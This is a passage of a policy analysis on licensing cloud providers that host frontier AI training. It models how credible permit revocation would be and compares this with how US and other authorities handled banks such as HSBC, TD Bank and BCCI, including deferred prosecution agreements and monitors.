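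After the bankruptcy, the trustees could not read the bank's records because they were on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft argued that nobody could force it to risk breaking sanctions law. In May a judge in Amsterdam ordered it to open the records within 48 hours or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. According to Wessels (2023), *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, the judge did not tell the trustees to ask the authorities for an exemption first because that would have taken months and thousands of creditors were waiting.

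Most savers got their money back quickly. The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme had paid out about 95% of the guaranteed €672 million by 1 June, and only about €35 million fell outside the guarantee. Bank customers have this protection because governments have long experience of failing banks, but cloud customers have nothing comparable.

The United States and Britain suffered very little harm from this. The savers were mostly Dutch and German, and Dutch banks had paid for the guarantee fund. A government can go through with a penalty much more easily when the victims live in another country and the target is small. The permit authority in a hyperscale provider's home country would have neither advantage.

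### Room at the other providers

Amsterdam Trade Bank was one customer looking for new suppliers. After a full revocation, every customer of the provider would be looking at once. Let s be the closed provider's share of the market. The remaining companies have a share of 1 − s and must take on s as well, so they have to grow by:

s / (1 − s)

| Provider that closes | Market share | Growth needed from the others |
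|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 16% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure | 19% | 23% |
| AWS | 26% | 35% |
| Invented provider | 30% | 43% |

For the hypothetical provider with 30% of the market, this is 30/70, or about 43%. That is less alarming than it looks, because the whole market grew by 55% last year and at that pace would grow by 43% in about ten months.

But the providers have already promised much of their new capacity to other customers. At the end of September 2026, Google Cloud had about $561 billion of contracts still to fulfil, and its parent company was buying computing power from outside suppliers to keep up with demand, according to Qian (2026), in *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*. Omdia puts AWS's order book at $244 billion at the end of 2025. Customers of a closed provider would have to wait behind those who already have contracts.

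Some of the new capacity would also be unsuitable, because AI accelerators are a poor replacement for the storage and general-purpose processors that run a hospital's records. Omdia notes that AI is increasing demand for those as well, so hospitals would be competing with AI developers for them. Market shares are only a rough guide to capacity, since they measure money rather than equipment.

If another company could take over the closed provider's data centres and keep them running, the other providers would hardly need to grow. Without a takeover, full revocation would probably cause months of shortage, and customers with the least money or the oldest software would wait longest.

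### What it takes to deter a provider

Suppose a provider would gain G by renting a cluster to an unlicensed developer, or by choosing not to ask who the developer is. The authority detects and proves the violation with probability d. If it does, the provider pays a fine F and, with carry-through probability c, also loses its permit, which costs it L.

If the authority never proves anything, the provider pays nothing. If it does, the provider expects to lose F, plus L multiplied by the chance of actually losing the permit. The threat deters the violation if:

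d(F + cL) > G

The same condition can tell us how believable the threat has to be:

c > (G/d − F) / L

Suppose a violation is worth $2 billion, the authority has a 50% chance of proving it, and the fine is $1 billion. G/d is then $4 billion, so after subtracting the fine, the threat of revocation has to cover the remaining $3 billion.

Suppose full revocation would cost the provider $500 billion. The threat of it deters the provider if c is more than 3/500, or 0.6%. If partial revocation would cost $40 billion, the threat of it deters the provider if c is more than 3/40, or 7.5%.

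These losses are invented, but their size is not absurd relative to AWS's profits. Qian gives AWS an operating profit of about $17.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $500 billion is about seven years of profit and $40 billion is about seven months.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh their expected gains against the expected punishment. A government can therefore deter the same crime with either a small chance of a severe punishment or a large chance of a mild one. Since detectives are expensive and fines cost society almost nothing to collect, there is a case for high fines and fewer detectives.

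Revocation doesn't fit Becker's reasoning very well. He distinguished between fines, which mostly move money from the offender to the public, and punishments such as prison, which also impose a loss on society. Full revocation would impose a large loss, and it might well harm the provider's customers more than the provider itself. Becker also assumed that convicted offenders are punished, so he didn't need to consider separately whether the threat was credible.

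If c is zero, only the fine is left, and in the example it would have to exceed $4 billion. AWS earned that much in about three weeks of the third quarter. Perhaps the authority should just ask for a bigger fine.

John Coffee, a law professor, described the classic objection in his article *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981). A company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, no fine will deter it when its chance of being caught is below 10%. Even a fine that took everything would cost it less than $1 million on average.

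This limit matters for small firms, but Amazon, which had revenue of almost $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, is far from reaching it. The law would probably cap the fine well below what the company could pay. Coffee's second worry, which applies better to cloud providers, was that heavy penalties on a company also hurt its employees and customers, which gives a court a reason to be lenient.

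His remedy was an "equity fine", which a company would pay in new shares to a fund for victims. Existing shareholders would lose part of their investment, but the company would keep its cash and continue operating. If a company worth $2 trillion gave the fund a 2% stake, its shareholders would lose $40 billion, as much as in the hypothetical partial revocation, but hospitals would keep their servers. Proposals for licensing cloud providers discuss this option surprisingly little.

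The provider can pay a fine, however large, and keep the cluster running. If the authority is worried about what the developer is training on the cluster, it needs a penalty that also makes the provider stop running it.

Both kinds of penalty depend heavily on detection. The following table holds the gain at $2 billion and varies only the chance of proving the violation.

| Chance of proof (d) | Fine needed if there is no revocation | c needed for full revocation, with a $1bn fine | c needed for partial revocation, with a $1bn fine |
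|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4bn | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 25% | $8bn | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 10% | $20bn | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| 5% | $40bn | 7.8% | 97.5% |

With a 5% chance of proof, the authority would have to carry out partial revocation almost every time. The provider would be just as hard to deter as in the last row if the chance of proof were still 50% but the violation were worth $20 billion. A gain that large is plausible for a provider with a large stake in the next frontier model.

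The authority can also try to take away the gain. In the formula, the provider keeps G even after it is caught. If it had to give up the whole gain, for example by surrendering its earnings from the model, it would profit only when nobody caught it. With a 50% chance of proof, the necessary c would fall from 0.6% to 0.2% for full revocation, and from 7.5% to 2.5% for partial revocation.

The analysis so far treats the provider as a single person who cares about the company's value. But managers make the decisions, and their bonuses may depend on this year's AI revenue. They may also have left before any revocation takes effect, so the threat could worry them much less than it would worry shareholders.

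### Whether the authority would go through with it

So far c has been just a number, but it depends on the authority's own choice. Once it has proved a violation, a sensible authority will revoke the permit only if:

V > H + K

V is the value of enforcing the rule, including the danger it would stop and the deterrent effect on other providers. H is the harm to third parties, and K is the legal and political burden, such as years in court or a trade dispute with the provider's home government. The provider can't know exactly how the authority will judge these, so c is the provider's estimate of the chance that V will exceed H + K. As third parties depend more on the provider, H rises and c falls.

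Another invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the provider thinks V is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion. If partial revocation would cause $30 billion of harm and other costs, there is a 70% chance that V is larger, far above the 7.5% that partial revocation needs. If full revocation would cause $150 billion, V can never be large enough, so c is zero and the threat of a $500 billion loss does not deter the provider.

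The result assumes that V is at most $100 billion, but an AI disaster could be much worse. If a provider knowingly hosted a model that killed thousands of people, the public might demand full revocation even if it harmed the banks. The threshold is only 0.6%, about one in 170, and a cautious board might not want to bet that the chance of revocation was smaller.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) discussed threats that leave something to chance. A country that may not be willing to start a nuclear war over a small dispute can still frighten its opponent by taking steps that might get out of hand. The threat of full revocation could work a little like this. Officials might never choose revocation calmly, but an angry legislature or an unexpected court ruling could bring it about.

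A small chance of revocation seems a weak foundation for a licensing system. Nobody can measure whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%, and that difference determines whether the threat works. Managers who have never seen a full revocation are likely to treat the chance as zero. They can judge the risk of a penalty much better if the authority uses it every few years.

An authority that can revoke a permit in part or in full will also find it hard to justify full revocation. If partial revocation stops the dangerous training, closing the rest of the business would do great harm to hospitals and shops and add very little safety. The only extra benefit would be to deter other providers.

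Partial revocation is therefore more likely to meet its threshold, even though that threshold is more than 12 times higher. This holds only if the authority can separate frontier-scale services from the rest and has a reasonable chance of proving a violation. If it catches only one violation in 20, partial revocation will rarely be enough.

The law could keep both partial and full revocation. Suppose c is 5% for partial revocation and 0.3% for full revocation, with no chance of both happening. Neither alone would deter the provider in the original example. But partial revocation adds $2 billion to the expected penalty after proof and full revocation adds $1.5 billion, for a total of $3.5 billion, which is more than the $3 billion needed.

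Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) makes the best-known case for keeping a severe penalty in reserve. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the bottom, through persuasion and warning letters. Fines and prosecution come higher up, and at the top are suspension and finally revocation of the licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies cooperate with the milder measures because they know the regulator can impose harsher ones.

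Ayres and Braithwaite warned about regulators whose only serious power, such as taking a television station off the air, is too drastic for all but extraordinary cases. Companies know this, so they can safely ignore the threat in ordinary ones. A permit law with no penalties between a modest fine and full revocation would have the same problem.

### Threats that look different afterwards

Before any violation, the authority has good reason to threaten full revocation. If providers believe the threat, they obey the rules, and no hospital loses the cloud services it depends on. Once a provider has broken the rules, the threat has already failed to deter it, and revoking the permit would harm the hospitals that use its services. The authority will be tempted to accept a fine and an apology instead. Providers can anticipate this, so they may not believe the threat in the first place.

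Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government prefers that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. But people know that the government will protect them once enough houses are there, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams.

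An authority that cares about its reputation can partly escape the problem. It will be dealing with the same few companies for decades, and if it lets one provider off, the others will notice. It therefore has a reason to carry out a penalty that looks foolish in the single case. However, a reputation for toughness may not carry over from small companies to large ones, because closing a minor provider with 50 customers is very little evidence of what would happen to Microsoft.

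Lawmakers could instead make revocation automatic after a serious violation. That would formally raise c, but officials who dreaded the result could investigate more slowly or decide that the violation wasn't serious enough. This would lower d instead of c, and the provider would be no more deterred than before. Lawmakers could also repeal the rule as soon as it applied to a company that everyone needed.

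British law does the opposite, because the stability test in section 312R reassures the provider as well as the banks' customers. A law probably can't reassure one without reassuring the other.

### The reward for being indispensable

A provider can influence c. The more hospitals, banks and ministries depend on it, and the harder it is for them to leave, the more revocation would harm third parties and the less likely it becomes. In the invented example, if a provider lowered its chance of full revocation from 1% to 0.5% and the chance of proof were 50%, its expected penalty would fall by $1.25 billion.

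It would be hard to prove that a company was doing this deliberately, because providers already want to win and keep customers. A discount for hospitals looks the same whether the aim is to win business or to make the authority nervous about revocation. The same is true of technical decisions, such as running AI training and ordinary hosting on shared systems, which may save money but would also make partial revocation harder.

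Bank mergers offer some evidence that companies will pay for this kind of protection. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?* (2013), Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in total in eight deals that took a bank past $100 billion in assets, and they connected this with the belief that a government would rescue a bank of that size. Being rescued from failure is different from escaping punishment, but both depend on how much everyone else would suffer.

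Customers unintentionally make the threat of revocation less credible. A hospital that thinks revocation will never happen has no reason to pay for a second provider or to practise moving its records. Thousands of other customers have no reason to either, so revocation would still do great harm and the authority remains reluctant to use it, much as a government ends up building dams once people have built houses on a flood plain. If customers thought revocation was possible, some would prepare for it, and the authority would have less to fear from carrying it out.

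## Banks that kept their charters after serious violations

Under American law, a bank convicted of money laundering can lose its federal charter, the licence that lets it operate. This has been the case for more than thirty years, and in that time several of the world's largest banks have admitted to serious crimes involving drug money or sanctions. All of them kept their right to operate in the United States. The way officials avoided revocation is probably the best available guide to how they would treat a large cloud provider.

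### What section 93(d) requires

Congress passed the rule in October 1992, a little over a year after regulators in several countries closed BCCI, an international bank where fraud was widespread. It is now section 93(d) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Violation of provisions of chapter*. It applies to federally chartered banks, called national banks, and to the federally licensed branches of foreign banks. The Comptroller of the Currency makes the decision, as head of the agency that charters national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

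The procedure has five steps:

1. A court convicts the bank of one of the offences on the law's list.
2. The Attorney General notifies the Comptroller in writing.
3. The Comptroller issues a notice of intention to end all the bank's "rights, privileges, and franchises", and schedules a hearing.
4. After the hearing, the Comptroller decides whether to end the charter.
5. The bank can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court, but the decision takes effect in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

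The third step depends on the offence. If the conviction is for money laundering under section 1956 or 1957 of Title 18, the Comptroller must issue the notice and schedule the hearing. If it is for an offence under section 5322 or 5324 of Title 31, such as failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme or evading the rules on reporting large cash transactions, the Comptroller may do so but does not have to.

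When a bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller must hold a hearing but does not have to revoke its charter. Before deciding, the Comptroller must consider how much the directors and senior executives knew, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent the offence, how fully it cooperated, and whether it has improved its controls since. The Comptroller must also consider how much closing the bank would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit.

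That last factor is a form of third-party harm, but it carries less weight than the stability test in Britain's section 312R, because the Comptroller can decide that a community's loss is worth accepting. The wording also suggests that Congress was thinking about a town that might lose its only bank rather than a worldwide crisis.

The law protects anyone who buys a bank in good faith, so an offender could sell its business to an owner uninvolved in the violations, and customers would keep their accounts. A cloud permit law could include the same protection, which would give a provider's shareholders a reason to sell before the hearing. However, few companies could afford to buy Microsoft's cloud business, and competition authorities might object to most of those buyers.

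Section 93(d) applies only after a conviction, so prosecutors control whether the Comptroller has to consider revoking the charter. They can avoid the question by settling the case or choosing a different charge.

### HSBC and the hearing that never happened

HSBC's case is unusually well documented because some of the officials' emails became public in *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee. The committee did not officially adopt the report, and the staff were criticising a Democratic administration in an election year. They worked from Treasury records because the Justice Department had not handed over its own, so the emails show what Treasury officials heard about the prosecutors' thinking. That account may be incomplete.

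The violations are undisputed. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC's American bank, which had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. Other parts of the group spent years removing references to countries such as Iran from payment messages so that American banks' filters would not stop the payments.

By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended that HSBC plead guilty. The head of the section told other agencies on a 4 September call that the department was considering this. Officials from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, were on the call. A Treasury official later called the announcement a "bombshell".

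George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve on 10 September and copied the US Treasury secretary. He suggested that American authorities were demanding more from British banks than from American ones. He warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble to other institutions, particularly in Europe and Asia.

The agencies spoke again the next day. OCC staff said that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on the charter, and they could not rule out a hearing. FSA officials said that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster. They did not specifically oppose a prosecution, but they wanted every agency to have contingency plans first. The prosecutors said they were still very strongly considering a prosecution.

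At that point, prosecutors were apparently considering a plea only to reporting offences, so the Comptroller would not have had to hold a hearing. HSBC might have kept its charter even after a hearing, but depositors and trading partners might have withdrawn their money as soon as they heard about it. The FSA was as worried about the early steps of the procedure as about revocation itself.

On 7 November the US attorney general, Eric Holder, joined a meeting with HSBC's executives, and the Justice Department offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions. HSBC signed in December and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. Because HSBC was not convicted, section 93(d) did not apply.

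House Financial Services Committee Republican staff conclude that the department's leaders overruled their own specialists because they feared the effect on the financial system. This is probably right. Holder told senators much the same a few months later, though he then backed away from it, and HSBC's admissions make it unlikely that weak evidence was the reason. It is harder to know how much Osborne's letter mattered, because the FSA gave prosecutors the same warning directly and presumably would have done so without the letter.

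Nobody seems to have measured the harm that prosecution would do. Treasury official David Cohen told senators that the Justice Department had asked how a criminal case would affect the financial system, and that the Treasury had been unable to offer a meaningful assessment. The department was therefore weighing the value of enforcement against H in the earlier formula, which was largely a guess. The most alarming guesses came from the bank's home government and its regulator, who had good reason to worry but also had a national champion to protect. An authority that might someday want to revoke a cloud provider's permit should make its own estimate of the harm well before it has a case.

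### TD Bank pleads guilty

Twelve years later, prosecutors did convict a large bank. TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, was the tenth-largest bank in the United States, with about $367 billion in assets and more than 1,100 branches, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). It had over 10 million American customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's charges (2024).

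TD failed to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme from January 2014 to October 2023. Its executives kept the programme's budget roughly flat while the bank grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks laundered more than $670 million through its accounts.

The leader of one network, whom prosecutors called David, gave gift cards to TD branch employees while his group moved $470 million. He said he chose TD because it had by far the most permissive rules. Five TD employees helped another network send $39 million to Colombia.

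On 10 October 2024, the bank and the holding company that directly owns it pleaded guilty. The bank admitted one count of conspiracy under section 371 of Title 18, the general federal conspiracy law. It had conspired to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate reports of cash transactions, and launder money. The holding company admitted two reporting offences for causing the bank's failures.

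| Company | Conviction | Effect under section 93(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Any national bank | Money laundering (section 1956 or 1957) | The Comptroller must give notice and schedule a hearing |
| Any national bank | Reporting offences (section 5322 or 5324) | The Comptroller may do so |
| TD Bank | Conspiracy (section 371) | None, because the offence is not on the list |
| TD's holding company | Reporting offences (sections 5322 and 5324) | None, because it is not a national bank |

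In a letter to the Justice Department, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and longtime critic of the large banks, argued that the department appeared to have designed the charges to spare TD a hearing (Warren, 2024). The Comptroller would have had to hold one if the bank itself had pleaded guilty to money laundering, and could have chosen to hold one if it had pleaded guilty to the reporting offences. Warren called the result "absurd legal gymnastics" and complained that no senior executive faced charges.

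Her suspicion is more plausible because section 1956 has its own offence of conspiring to launder money, and a conviction for it would have been a conviction under that section. Prosecutors instead used the general conspiracy law, section 371. They may have had an innocent reason, since section 371 let them combine the laundering and both reporting failures in a single count.

In its December 2024 reply, the U.S. Department of Justice said it had consulted the OCC, two other American banking regulators and Canada's bank regulator, and had considered their views. Its prosecutors must weigh eleven factors before charging a company. One is "collateral consequences", which covers disproportionate harm to people who have not been proved personally culpable, and the effect on the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with the bank also mentions possible harm to innocent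 employees, investors and customers.

The department did not dispute Warren's reading of section 93(d) or explain why it had chosen section 371. It had considered the consequences and consulted the agency that would have held the hearing before it settled on charges that made a hearing unnecessary. Warren's letter does not prove that the department was trying to avoid the hearing.

TD might well have kept its charter after a hearing. The first two factors were clearly against it, because senior people had known about the problems for years and the bank's policies were poor. Its cooperation was mixed. For example, it had reviewed hundreds of hours of surveillance video for investigators but had not told them about a well-known gap in its monitoring. It had started but not finished improving its controls. The Comptroller would have had to weigh these factors against the interests of 10 million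 customers and the towns that relied on TD's branches. But he would have had to explain his decision, and other banks would have learned what it takes to lose a charter.

### The calculation behind the fine

The department replied that TD had to pay the legal maximum of $500,000 for each of 3,587 days. That comes to about $1.79 billion, but the department then gives a fine of "more than $1.4 billion". The holding company's plea agreement, in the Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, explains the difference.

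| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| $500,000 a day from 1 January 2014 to 30 October 2023 | $1,795,000,000 |
| Plus the bank's profit from the offence | $723,098 |
| Maximum fine | $1,795,723,098 |
| Minus 20% for partial cooperation and improvements | $359,144,619.60 |
| Minus pay that the bank had withheld from employees | $2,065,000 |
| Agreed fine | $1,434,513,478.40 |

The dates in the plea agreement span 3,590 days, three more than the figure in the department's letter. The daily rate was the legal maximum, but the final fine was about 20% below the total at that rate. The bank also forfeited $452 million, which brought the criminal penalties to almost $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. Regulators' penalties raised the total to about $3.09 billion.

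The fine was nearly 2,000 times the $723,098 profit figure. If that were all TD gained, the fine would have been large enough to deter the bank even if it had expected only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught. But the figure probably excludes most of TD's gains, including ten years of savings on staff and software. A cloud authority would have similar difficulty working out what a provider had earned from one unlicensed customer, especially if the provider also owned shares in that customer.

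Judge Esther Salas approved the deal in November 2024. According to the transcript in *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2024), she had never rejected this kind of agreed sentence since joining the court in 2011, because the lawyers know more about the case than she does. She was confident that TD would behave better under supervision, but she asked the prosecutor why the deal would deter other banks. The prosecutor answered that other banks would see the penalties and check their own programmes. The fine was more than twice the top of the range in the sentencing guidelines, and the judge thought it was probably the highest she had ever imposed.

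TD also accepted serious penalties, including an outside monitor and a cap on its American growth. Between 2012 and 2024, the government became willing to convict a very large bank, but only in a way that did not put its charter at issue. A bank executive who followed both cases would now take the risk of conviction more seriously but would probably still put the chance of losing the charter near zero.

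### When a second authority controls a licence

New York State can license foreign banks' branches, so a federal promise not to close a bank may not protect its New York branches. On 14 August 2012, the state's Department of Financial Services settled with Standard Chartered, another London bank, over claims that it had illegally processed at least $250 billion in transactions with Iran. Federal authorities settled with the bank in December. The Economist, as quoted by House Financial Services Committee Republican staff, said that HSBC's and Standard Chartered's December deals had ended uncertainty about whether they could operate in America. Both banks' shares rose on the day the authorities announced the fines.

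Investors may simply have been pleased that the fines were no larger. But some apparently thought the banks could lose access to the American market, and so put the carry-through probability above zero, even though no bank of that size had lost access for such violations.

Federal officials also worried about the state regulator. According to the staff report, federal agencies moved at what one Treasury official called "alarming speed" to finish their HSBC case before New York's regulator could act. An agency reluctant to impose a severe penalty may have to move faster if another agency could impose one first.

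If two authorities could each revoke a provider's permit, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would revoke it would be about 2%, up from 1% with one authority. The real increase would probably be smaller, because both authorities would worry about the same hospitals that rely on the provider. Two authorities could also give the provider conflicting orders, which is a serious drawback for one extra percentage point.

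In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay federal and state authorities almost $9 billion. French ministers had complained that the penalty was disproportionate, and President François Hollande had raised the case with President Obama, but the bank was still convicted and given a record fine. It kept its American licences, however, and New York State settled for a temporary ban on some of its dollar payments.

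BNP's crime was not on section 93(d)'s list, so the Comptroller did not have to hold a hearing. The case still shows the effects of a conviction separately from those of losing a licence. In 2012, officials had treated a guilty plea by HSBC as the start of a process that might end in disaster. Less than two years later, BNP, a bank of comparable importance, pleaded guilty, and its customers could carry on much as before.

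### BCCI, and whether size explains the difference

BCCI did lose its licences. Regulators in Britain, Luxembourg, the United States and several other countries closed it in a coordinated operation on 5 July 1991. It had about $20 billion in assets and offices in around 70 countries, but HSBC was more than 100 times larger in 2012. Many depositors lost access to their savings. The council of Scotland's Western Isles had deposited more than £20 million.

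The obvious explanation is that BCCI was small enough to close. Unlike HSBC and BNP, it also had no powerful home government behind it. It was incorporated in Luxembourg, which had very few bank supervisors, and ran much of its business from London. Its main shareholders, in Abu Dhabi, objected to the closure but could not stop it.

In January 1990, BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money. It forfeited about $15 million and stayed open for another 18 months. Regulators closed it after auditors found that it had used false accounts to hide enormous losses. It could not repay its depositors, so many of them would have lost money even if it had stayed open, and new customers could have lost money too. Closing a bank like that does much less extra harm than closing one that can pay its debts.

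MBaer, a small Swiss bank that closed in 2026, better fits the simple explanation that a bank's size determines whether it keeps its charter, since few people outside the bank depended on it.

Two American cases fit the too-big-to-sanction explanation less well. Broadway National Bank, a small bank in New York, pleaded guilty in 2002 to failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme and failing to report suspicious transactions. Riggs Bank, in Washington, pleaded guilty in 2005 to reporting failures involving accounts connected to the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and the government of Equatorial Guinea. The Comptroller could have started proceedings to end either charter under the optional part of section 93(d), but both banks kept their charters. PNC, a larger bank, bought Riggs a few months after its plea.

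Closing Broadway National would not have caused a global crisis. Regulators seem reluctant to close any solvent bank that might be repaired, whatever its size. They may think that a fine and new managers will fix the problem, or that customers should not have to move their accounts because of something the compliance department did.

Size probably explains why HSBC avoided a conviction, since officials openly discussed the bank's importance in their emails, but it does not explain the whole pattern. These are only a handful of cases, mostly famous ones, and large banks differ from small ones in other ways. For example, large banks can afford to hire thousands of compliance staff after a scandal, which makes it more believable that they will fix their problems.

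The American record suggests that a cloud authority might hesitate to revoke even a small provider's permit unless the provider was beyond saving or thoroughly fraudulent. Size may therefore not be the only obstacle to making the threat of revocation credible.

### The fear of convicting a company

Much of the caution about HSBC came from the idea that a conviction by itself could destroy a firm. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, and within months it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

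Andersen was a special case, though, because auditors depend almost entirely on their reputation, and its clients had been leaving since the scandal began. Federal rules also barred convicted firms from auditing public companies, so in practice the conviction revoked Andersen's licence for its main business.

Large banks have since been convicted of crimes and stayed in business. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May 2014 to helping Americans evade taxes, a few weeks before BNP's plea. A year later, Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, after years of losses and a run by depositors.

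In hindsight, the fear that a guilty plea would automatically bring down HSBC looks exaggerated. But the banks that later pleaded guilty survived partly because regulators let them keep their licences and, in several cases, exempted them from rules that would have barred a convicted bank from some kinds of business. These cases show that a company can survive a criminal conviction, but they provide very little evidence about whether a company or its customers could cope if it lost its licence.

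### From bank charters to cloud permits

A cloud authority would probably face much of the same pressure. The provider's home government would warn of disaster, as Osborne did, and the authority would find it hard to check the warning. Officials would also look for a penalty that left the provider's permit in place, and the banking cases suggest they would find one.

Section 93(d) is a warning for anyone drafting a permit law. Congress made the hearing compulsory but left the choice of charge to prosecutors. A cloud law could cover conspiracy, parent companies and violations that providers admit in settlements, but each addition would give prosecutors another reason to drop the case or accept a vaguer admission. It would probably be better to let the permit authority establish the violation itself, as British regulators do under section 312R. The same officials would then have to decide whether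 to revoke the permit, and to defend their decision.

Cloud providers are less vulnerable to panic than banks. A bank can collapse if a rumour leads depositors to withdraw their money in an afternoon, which is why the FSA feared even the threat of a hearing on HSBC's charter. A hospital cannot move its records to another cloud that quickly, and the provider's servers will keep working while lawyers argue about its permit. A cloud authority could therefore hold a public hearing with much less risk than the Comptroller could. New customers might stay away until the hearing ended, and that loss of business would make it a useful penalty in itself.

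When the authority withdraws a permit, a bank's customers are better protected than a cloud provider's. American regulators insure most deposits. They can also often move a failed bank's accounts to another bank over a weekend, because a dollar is the same at any bank. A hospital's software, however, may need months of work before it runs properly on a different cloud. The Comptroller was reluctant to close banks despite these protections, so a cloud authority without them would have even more reason to hesitate.

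But officials in the banking cases had less to gain from revocation than officials in a cloud case might. HSBC's sanctions violations had ended by 2006 and its worst failures over drug money by 2010, two years before the settlement. The period covered by TD's fine ended almost a year before its plea. Closing either bank would have punished past crimes and frightened other banks, but it would not have recovered the drug money. A cloud provider might still be running the dangerous training job when its case reached the authority. Officials had good reason to spare HSBC in 2012, but they might have decided differently if cartels had still been laundering money through the bank.

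## Deferred prosecution agreements and monitors as substitutes

Prosecutors who don't want to close or convict a large company usually make a deal with it. The company pays, promises to change and often lets an outsider check its progress. A cloud provider about to lose its permit would almost certainly offer a similar deal, so it matters whether companies keep these promises and what happens when they don't.

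### From charge to dismissal

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge in court, usually at the same time as the agreement. The company admits a written statement of facts, pays a fine and perhaps compensation, and takes on duties such as reporting new offences and improving its compliance programme. Prosecutors then hold the charge for a fixed term, often three years.

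At the end of the agreement's term, prosecutors decide whether the company has done enough. If it has, they ask the court to dismiss the charge, and the company has no conviction. If it hasn't, they can extend the term or take the company to trial, where the agreement usually lets them use the company's admissions against it. The agreement lets prosecutors decide at their own discretion whether the company has breached it.

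A non-prosecution agreement imposes similar duties, but no charge is pending while the company carries them out. A plea agreement results in a conviction, though the company may also accept the same duties and the same kind of monitor, as TD Bank did.

A permit authority could use this structure without a criminal charge. It would prove the violation, order the permit revoked, and postpone the revocation while the provider kept its promises, much as the United States has done with some export bans.

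### Why American judges have little say

A federal criminal trial normally has to start within 70 days, so the parties to a deferred prosecution agreement need a judge's approval to pause that deadline. In 2015 a judge in Washington refused to approve a pause for Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company that had broken sanctions on Iran and other countries, because he thought the agreement was too lenient. An appeals court overruled him in 2016. It held that charging decisions belong to prosecutors, so a judge may check that an agreement is a genuine attempt to let the company prove its good conduct, but may not reject it as too lenient.

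The judge in HSBC's case approved the bank's agreement in 2013 but insisted on supervising it, and he received a report from the bank's monitor. When a customer with a mortgage complaint asked to read the report, the judge ordered the release of a redacted version. An appeals court in New York reversed that order in 2017. It held that the report was not a court document because the judge had no authority to supervise the agreement without some sign of misconduct by the prosecutors.

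British judges have more power. They must find that an agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. A cloud law could copy this test. Doing so would slow each deal, but someone independent would have to explain in public why the provider was keeping its permit.

### What a monitor does

The company nominates its own monitor under the rules that *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) set for the Justice Department's Criminal Division. It proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. The candidates must not have worked for the company in the previous two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and can ask for other names. The company pays the monitor, and a monitor who hopes for more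 work has to impress both the prosecutors who approve monitors and the companies that nominate them.

TD's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice requires the bank to give the monitor full access to relevant records, premises and employees, even outside the United States. TD may try to withhold confidential legal advice, but if the monitor objects, it must tell prosecutors what it is withholding and why. The monitor's job is to find out whether the new controls work, starting with the riskiest business. The monitor does not have to reinvestigate the old crimes or check every part of the bank, and can rely on the bank's own auditors if they seem trustworthy.

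The work consists of at least three reviews. These are the latest dates if every step takes as long as the agreement allows and nobody grants an extension:

| Step | Days after TD hires the monitor |
|---|---|
| First work plan | 60 |
| First review starts | 120 |
| First report | 270 |
| TD has carried out the first recommendations | 420 |
| Second review starts | 450 |
| Second report | 570 |
| Third review starts | 720 |
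| Third report | 840 |
| Final report, certifying the programme if it is good enough | 1,065 |

TD has to carry out each of the monitor's recommendations unless it objects and proposes an alternative. After the first report, it has 60 days to object, and then 45 days to reach a compromise with the monitor. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to the prosecutors, and TD does not have to act on that recommendation in the meantime.

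If the monitor finds signs of new misconduct, it must immediately tell both the bank and the prosecutors. But in serious cases, such as those involving senior managers or national security, it should normally tell only the prosecutors. If the controls are still inadequate after the third review, prosecutors can extend the monitor's term or declare a breach.

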